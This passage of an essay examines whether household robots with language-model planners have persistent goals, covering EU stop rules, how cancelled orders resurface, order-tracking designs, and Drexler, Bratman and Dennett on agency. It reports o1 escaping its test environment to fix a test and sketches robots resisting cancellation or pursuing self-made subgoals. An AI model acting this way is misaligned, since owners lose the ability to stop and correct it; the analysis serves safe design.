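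The rules for an emergency stop are stricter. The stop command has to stay in force until someone releases the device, and releasing it may permit a restart but not cause one. If Ana twists the red button back out, the arm must not reach for the fifth plate on its own. The same regulation requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns, and that a stop command already given still take effect.

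These rules are hard to apply to humanoids. A normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors, which is safe for an arm bolted to a bench but would make a humanoid that has to balance fall over. The regulation also requires machines to be stable and forbids them to drop what they are holding. It does allow an operational stop, which leaves the power on while the control system monitors whether the machine stays still. It also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, which could include lowering the robot into a crouch. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively.

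The regulation has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must also assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, and machines that contain them.

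It's unclear how this applies to a planner like ER 2. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, but saved notes can change what it does from one day to the next. A defined task is also harder to specify for a robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction than for one that welds doors. Some home robots may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules.

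The EU's AI Act won't directly fill the gap for now. In May 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*). The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift driver whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague, with no record to explain why. The machinery regulation does require some decision records, but they are only for national authorities that ask for them, so the driver would have no right to them under that provision.

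These requirements all concern dangerous movement. For example, the European Union requires that when machines are designed to work together, a stop control can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. If Ana cancels a parcel and a second robot safely continues packing it, that rule doesn't help her.

### How a cancelled order comes back

At 20:14, Ana cancels tonight's job because her guests want to keep talking at the table. The robot puts the fourth plate down and stops. The cancelled order could still come back in at least three ways. These are possibilities based on how such systems store and share text, not on reported accidents.

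A copied task list can bring back a cancelled job. The app copied the 20:00 job to the robot, but Ana's cancellation reached only the robot. The app still lists the job as unfinished, so it sends it again the next time it synchronises.

Another is a stale summary. To save space, the program had replaced the early conversation with the note "Ana wants the table cleared; three plates done". If the cancellation later drops out of the history but the note stays, the planner's input still contains a clear request. GPT-4o-mini's camera error shows that a model can treat an old state in its history as current.

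Another robot can also bring the order back. Before Ana spoke, the humanoid had sent a kitchen robot the message "plates are coming, load the dishwasher". The kitchen robot waited, then replied, "Three plates missing, please bring them." To the humanoid's planner, this looked like a new request.

A designer can block all three by keeping one authoritative list of orders and having every other copy refer to it by number:

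```
order 41
    task:       clear the table
    asked by:   Ana
    status:     cancelled by Ana at 20:14
    expires:    22:00 tonight

order 42
    task:       load the dishwasher
    asked by:   humanoid's planner, for order 41
    status:     follows order 41

before each step:
    look up the order and any order it depends on
    if either is not active, or has expired:
        put down anything in the gripper and stop
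```

The program marks order 41 as cancelled and keeps the entry, because without it an old copy arriving from the app would look like a new order. Database engineers call such a marker a tombstone. If a cancellation never reaches the list, the order still ends at its expiry time, though an end date can be wrong in other ways, as with household schedules.

Recording who asked for a task matters most when robots write the orders themselves. Order 42 depends on order 41, much as a subgoal in Cohen and Levesque's theory depends on the reason q for adopting it. When Ana cancels 41, the kitchen robot's job lapses too, and that robot's message about missing plates can't reinstate 41. Without the line "for order 41", the planner couldn't reliably distinguish what Ana wants from orders left over from another machine.

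The lookup should run in the outer loop, before the program passes any step to the VLA. Asking the planner in the prompt to check the list would be weaker, because GPT-4o-mini could write a refusal and move anyway. The designer also has to decide what the robot does when it can't reach the list. Stopping is the cautious choice when the robot is handling plates, but if it's carrying a pan of hot oil when the Wi-Fi drops, it should probably set the pan down on the stove first.

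## Does the whole system have goals of its own?

In that design, Ana's cancelled order stays cancelled because the program checks the order before every step and no part of the robot tries to restore it. When nobody cancels anything, the same robot retries failed grasps, drives around a chair in the doorway and returns after interruptions until the table is clear. A sceptic would cite the robot's response to the cancellation as proof that it has no goals, while an opponent would point to its persistence on other evenings.

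### The argument from the parts

The sceptic's argument has four steps:

```
1. Every model in the system runs briefly and then ends.
2. What lasts is text, images and maps, which people can read and delete.
3. Neither a finished computation nor a stored text holds a goal.
4. So the system as a whole has no goal.
```

Line 1 is nearly right. A VLA computes a second or so of movement, and a planner responds to one heartbeat. The outer loop runs all day, but it may contain only a timer and a few sentences. But a system made of short-lived parts can still have long-lived aims. A nerve cell fires for about a thousandth of a second, yet a person can intend for years to visit Japan.

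Line 2 is also mostly right, except for hidden memories and the models' learned parameters, which nobody can read in the ordinary way. But a text can work as a goal even if anyone can delete it. A man with severe memory loss might run his life from a notebook in which one page reads "visit Dad on Sundays". If his sister tore out the page, the visits would stop. Until then, he reads it and takes the bus every week, or a taxi when no bus comes. It would be odd to deny that he aims to visit his father. Line 2 matters more for control, since a system is easier to correct when its aims are in plain text.

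The step from line 3 to line 4 is the weakest, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) uses the brain as an example. If a "service" can be any part that does useful computation, then each lobe of a human brain is a service, yet together they still form a person with plans. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) notes that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent itself.

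Even if the agents in a system have goals, the system as a whole may not. Drexler pointed out in his 2019 report that there is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and that some agents in a system may exist to criticise others. He also argued that a client of several agents can talk to one of them or to its competitor, which would be impossible if they were all one entity.

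Drexler's point about communication is useful for robots because it depends on which components are connected, and an engineer can inspect that. In a typical household design, Ana can speak only to the planner. The planner instructs the VLA and receives reports from any separate success detector. That arrangement looks more like a single agent than the competing services Drexler had in mind. Two robots with separate planners fit his description better, since Ana can cancel the job with one while the other goes on packing.

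So the sceptic's argument fails as it stands, but this doesn't prove that the robot has a goal. Whether it has one depends on what the connected parts do together.

### Would a thermostat qualify?

The opposing argument is that a system's behaviour determines whether it has goals. *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device that responds to the consequences of its own behaviour, and so moves the system around it toward a target in many different environments. A car with every turn programmed in advance can follow one known route, but it can't adapt if a road closes. On this view, a robot that gets the plates into the dishwasher despite slips, blocked doorways and interruptions has that result as its goal, whether the target is stored in a prompt, a database or a network's parameters.

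The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this approach its best-known form. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses knowledge of what a thing is for, which is how people know that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. In the intentional stance, people treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given them. For Dennett, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many situations, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires.

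Dennett was willing to count a thermostat as a very simple case of a system with goals, but not a lectern. Someone could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying it wants to, but nobody needs to mention desires to predict that.

Suppose a thermostat is scheduled to keep a room at 19 degrees by day and 16 at night. The rule "turn on the heat when the room is below the setting" predicts everything it does. Assuming that it also wants warmth can make the predictions worse. A person who wanted a warm room would close an open window, but the thermostat would only keep the heat on while the room was below the setting.

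With the kitchen robot that prepares for eight dinner guests, however, the intentional stance gives Ana something that the code doesn't. An engineer could read the robot's whole outer loop without finding a rule about emptying the dishwasher. Ana has never seen the program, but she could predict that the robot will empty the dishwasher from the order to keep the kitchen clean and the entry in the calendar.

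It can also mislead her. If she believes that the robot simply wants a clean kitchen, she should expect it to object when an engineer deletes its hourly program, and it probably won't. It would be more accurate to say that the robot aims at a clean kitchen for as long as the order stands, which fits both its behavior with the dishwasher and its likely lack of objection to the deletion.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Nobody needs to reason that way about the thermostat, because its mechanism is simpler than any explanation based on desires. But nobody understands the mechanism of a language-model planner in enough detail to predict what it will do with the dishwasher, so people often can't make a prediction without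 attributing desires to it. It still makes sense to check such predictions against the parts that engineers understand, such as the timer.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree and rate agents on seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning and self-monitoring, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency. A robot vacuum that learns a map, wakes to check for dust and switches itself on and off has a little, much like a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle.

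By that measure, a thermostat with a schedule just about qualifies as having goals, and so does the hourly kitchen program. Since such simple systems qualify, we learn very little about how a household robot will behave by finding that it has a goal in this sense. Ben still wouldn't know, for instance, whether the robot will turn down his request because of something it has planned for later.

### Plans that rule things out

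The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention is more demanding. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he says that a plan made in advance settles a question about the future. The plan then raises problems about how to carry it out, rules out some of the possible solutions and guides action. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that on his view someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, and that it must be possible to carry out all of a person's plans together.

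A thermostat's setting does almost none of this. The thermostat can use only the heater, so it never has to search for another way to reach the set temperature. The setting also rules nothing out. If someone changes it from 19 degrees to 25, the thermostat has no earlier plan that could conflict with the new setting.

Suppose Ana's robot has a saved plan to clear up after dinner at 20:00, which will take 60 minutes of battery. At 19:15 the robot has 90 minutes left and no time to recharge, and Ben asks for 45 minutes of ironing:

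```
battery after ironing:    90 − 45 = 45 minutes
needed for dinner:                  60 minutes
shortfall:                          15 minutes
```

If the plan works as Bratman describes, it rules out ironing for the full 45 minutes. The robot might offer Ben half an hour of ironing, or ask Ana whether some of the dishes can wait. If the planner follows the newest sentence it receives, the robot will iron until 20:00 and run out of power before the dishes are done. Most of the planners in earlier sections would probably iron for the full time. They can look for new ways to reach a goal, but an existing order has little influence on which new orders they accept.

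Bratman had a practical reason for giving plans this role, since agents have limited time to think. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines an architecture for such an agent, in which a major job of the plans is to limit how much more reasoning the agent has to do. The heartbeat in Google's sample code does this crudely, because the planner calls `ack` instead of issuing a new step as long as the current one is going well. But this protects the current step for only a second at a time, whereas an evening plan needs protection for hours.

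### Can separate roles do the same work?

Drexler replies that people can get the benefits of long-term plans without building a unified agent. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, he divides a large task into roles. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose several plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans. Agents with schedules and budgets carry out the chosen one in small steps, and independent monitors report on the results. The plans are in writing, so other parts of the system, and often people, can read them.

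For the dinner, one model might propose emptying the dishwasher and another hiding the fruit bowl so nobody drops peel on the floor. A critic objects to hiding the fruit, and Ana picks the dishwasher plan. The VLA gets half an hour and permission to work in the kitchen. A separate model then checks whether the dishwasher is empty. The evening's aim has shaped much of the work, but no single model was in charge of it.

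This is useful for robots mainly because engineers can inspect the connections even when they can't interpret the models. Drexler observed in a 2019 report that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its outputs. If none of the VLA's inputs mention Saturday's party, the VLA isn't secretly preparing for it. The same reasoning gives much less assurance about a planner, because its training data included a vast amount of writing by people who wanted things.

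Current robots have only some of this separation. With ER 2, movement is a separate role, but the same planner proposes the steps, chooses among them and judges whether they worked. Drexler might not object to that for short jobs, since he says a single agent can be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car. He recommends open agencies for slower projects, such as building a factory. Running a household for a year falls between the two.

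Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service, in Drexler's sense, as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Each cleaning of the kitchen can meet that definition, but the hourly program that orders the cleanings has no last run, so the series can continue indefinitely. To keep the whole system within the definition, a designer would have to limit the series as well.

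### The pressure to join the roles

Ngo, who had discussed these ideas with Drexler, doubted that separate services would stay competitive. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent, because many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that between a service that understands and a service that writes essays. He also expected that connections between services designed for people to understand would lose out to connections learned in training.

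Ngo's reply applies most directly to robots where it discusses the overseer, a service that directs the others. He accepted that many services can be short-sighted by nature, but thought an overseer would probably need very long episodes because it has to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use the other services to achieve them. A household planner that runs all year and calls the VLA, the map and a shopping app would be a modest example of an overseer.

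*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, makes the economic case. People who use a map app don't really want directions, because what they want is to arrive without having to drive. A person who approves every step also slows everything down, and the faster the machine gets, the more the person's share of the time matters. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 steps, with 10 seconds of arm movement and 10 seconds of waiting for Ana's approval at each:

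```
with approval:                        20 × (10 + 10) = 400 seconds
with approval, arm infinitely fast:   20 × (0 + 10)  = 200 seconds
without approval, same arm:           20 × (10 + 0)  = 200 seconds
```

Dropping the approvals saves as much time as making the arm infinitely fast, and is much easier. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them, and that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective.

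These arguments seem right about convenience. If 80% of vacuum owners give the same order every day, as the Ecovacs representative said, the maker has an obvious reason to automate that order. But the result need not be one agent with one lasting aim. A schedule also relieves people of giving orders, and it has hardly any aim at all. The pressure toward a lasting aim should be strongest for tasks that benefit from preparation, such as the dinner, because a robot with no record of why it charged its battery may waste the charge.

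Physical Intelligence put planning and movement into a single model in π0.5, while Huh and colleagues dropped the VLA in HomeBody and let a replaceable planner call separate skills. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in AI agent design between autonomy and robustness on one side and transparency and steerability on the other. Some makers may well prefer a slightly clumsier robot that owners can understand and correct.

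Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, allows for some of this pressure. He argues that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. But he lists economic pressure and designs that maintain goals over time among the ways a system could come to behave differently. He calls the result contingent agency, because it depends on conditions and choices that people can change. His disagreement with Ngo and Branwen is therefore partly about what people will choose to build.

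### Five tests

An engineer can test a particular robot without settling any of this. The trials below use the order to clear up after dinner.

| Test | What the engineer does | Sign that the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the aim outlast the episode? | Ends the current run and starts the robot again | It takes up the remaining plates without a new order |
| Does it guide new plans? | Fills the dishwasher so that the usual plan can't work | It empties the dishwasher or washes the plates by hand |
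| Does it resist distraction? | Gives the robot a short unrelated job halfway through | It returns to the plates without a reminder |
| Does it shape which orders the system accepts? | Asks for ironing that would drain the battery | It refuses, bargains or asks which job matters more |
| Does it lapse when its giver withdraws it? | Has Ana cancel the order | It stops, and doesn't start again later |

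The engineer should also run the trials without a dinner order, because a robot that empties every full dishwasher it sees would appear to pass the planning test without having any goal for the evening.

The other four tests measure whether the system has an aim, while the withdrawal test helps to show whose aim it is. If the robot passes the other four and stops when Ana cancels, it has been pursuing her goal on her behalf. If it passes them and carries on after she cancels, the goal has become its own in the sense that people worry about.

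The table below applies the tests to four systems from earlier sections and to an always-on household robot. The household robot is only a design. It has the calendar and saved plans from the kitchen example and a single list of orders, each with a name and an expiry time. The idea is plausible, since Ahn and colleagues begin *AutoRT* with "keep the kitchen clean" as an example of the goals that people should be able to give robots. Many entries are inferences from how each system works, because its designers didn't run these tests.

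| System | Outlasts the episode | Guides new plans | Resists distraction | Shapes which orders it accepts | Lapses on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Outlasts each skill, but not "done" | Guides the next step, but not recovery from a failure | No; a new request replaces the old one | No | Only if someone stops the program or edits the prompt |
| Inner Monologue | Outlasts each skill, but not "done" | Yes; it found a lighter block | Partly; it retries after interference, but a person had to send it back to an earlier task | No; it switched to each new order | Yes, in one example |
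| AutoRT, single task | No | No | No; it moves on after a failure | No | Yes; a person can stop the robot |
| AutoRT, collecting varied data | Yes, for seven months | Barely; novelty scores didn't affect the next task | Yes; the program always returns to exploring | No; written rules filter the tasks | Yes, if staff end the project |
| HomeBody | The map does, but the request apparently doesn't | Yes; the results of skills affect the next choice | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
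| Always-on household robot | Yes, until the order expires | Yes | Yes, if the program reopens saved plans after interruptions | Yes, if the planner checks new orders against saved ones | Yes, if the program looks up the order before every step |

None of the four real systems clearly accepts or refuses orders based on an aim it already has. AutoRT rejects many tasks, but it does so because they are dangerous or too hard, and its filter can pass a task that would add nothing new to the data. Of the five tests, accepting or refusing orders in light of earlier ones is the closest to Bratman's idea of a plan, and it is also the behaviour most likely to annoy people if a designer gets it wrong.

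The household robot would have persistent goals in a fairly full sense, though they would be its owners' goals. A thermostat with a schedule keeps its setting overnight and switches to a new one when someone enters it, but it fails the tests for new plans, distraction and accepting orders.

### A new planner with the old notes

HomeBody's planner is designed to be replaceable. Suppose a company replaces the household robot's planner with another company's model at 02:00 but keeps the orders, plans and map. At 07:00 the new planner reads that Ana wants the kitchen clean until her guests leave on Sunday and that the dishwasher is half emptied, and the robot finishes emptying it.

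By the five tests, the aim has survived, so it can't have been only in the old planner. Drexler similarly argues that AI systems can have continuity of knowledge without the continuity of a "self". His example is a fleet of systems that share what each has learned, though no individual system persists. The order persists here too, and this doesn't require either planner to have any interest in its own survival.

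But the two planners may interpret the order differently. The old one counted the kitchen as clean when there were no dirty dishes, while the new one also throws out Ben's newspaper. The robot now pursues a different result under the same order, so part of the goal was in the old planner's interpretation. Before the swap, a careful company would run both planners on a few hundred saved pictures of the kitchen and compare their proposed actions.

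### An entry that nobody asked for

Suppose the planner finds that the dishwasher is low on salt and adds an entry to its own task list:

```
order 57
    task:       buy dishwasher salt every month
    asked by:   planner, for order 12
    status:     follows order 12

order 12
    task:       keep the kitchen clean
    asked by:   Ana
```

Chai and Railton observe that people still set the goals of most AI systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. Animals and people can also form and change their final goals. Order 57 is a subgoal. The robot wrote it, but it exists because of Ana's order and ends when her order does.

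If the planner leaves out the link to order 12, the robot will keep buying salt after Ana cancels that order. It might look for another shop when the first one runs out, or turn down a request for biscuits because the salt has used up the grocery money. It would then be pursuing something that nobody wants. Here the empty database field only leads to too much salt, but the same fault in a more consequential entry could do real damage.

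A designer can require that every entry trace back to a person's order and that anything else go to Ana as a suggestion. This helps but isn't enough, because a planner can trace almost anything to "keep the kitchen clean", including an entry to discourage Ben from cooking. Somebody still has to judge whether Ana would accept the subgoal, which is the critics' job in Drexler's scheme.

### A blank memory and the same weights

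Now suppose Ana deletes the orders, the schedule in the app, the plans and the map. The planner's weights, its learned parameters, stay the same. The aims in the deleted text are gone, so the sceptic seems to be right about them. Anything that recurs must come from the weights, the program or the house.

Dennett gives the example of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for predicting the program's moves, but no line in the program represented that idea. The tendency came from how the whole program worked. A planner's weights could produce similar tendencies, which would reappear in every episode even with no memory carried between episodes.

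Butter-Bench cleared the models' context between tasks, yet the models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target, even when a wall was in the way. This harmless pattern was a habit rather than a goal, since it interfered with the robot's only goal, which was to reach the target.

A learned disposition could be more like a goal than that. Drexler notes that language models learn from many examples of people who seek power, value their own survival and work toward long-term objectives, and can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. He adds that robot control and planning systems increasingly learn from human demonstrations, though usually one short episode at a time. He thinks such patterns are easier to change than an animal's basic drives, because they depend on context.

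*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some. An always-on loop might do this without anyone trying. Suppose that, because users gave high ratings to tidy rooms, a planner has a slight tendency to put things away unasked. Ana leaves her knitting on the sofa, and in one call out of 200 the planner has the robot put it in a cupboard. The rate is invented:

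```
one call an hour:      24 ÷ 200 = about one unrequested action every 8 days
one call a second:  3,600 ÷ 200 = 18 unrequested actions an hour
```

Ana would probably think it was a fluke if the calls came hourly, but with a call every second, the knitting would rarely stay out for five minutes. This requires no record of an aim. Whatever the robot puts away stays away until someone takes it out again, so the effects of many separate calls add up in the same direction.

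Some dispositions could affect how a system carries out any order. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A tendency to get around obstacles is useful when a planner has to deliver soup and a door is closed. But if the planner also treats a cancellation as an obstacle, every order becomes harder to withdraw.

Deleting a robot's memory would not remove such a disposition. A rule in the prompt might suppress it, but the program would have to include the rule in every call. More training might change it, and a different planner might not have it. To find out whether the disposition is a habit or something more like a goal, an engineer could start the robot many times with a blank memory and vary the obstacles. If the robot kept trying to put the knitting in a locked cupboard, that would be a habit. If it tried the drawer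 next, and then the shelf in the hall, it would be aiming to get the knitting out of sight.
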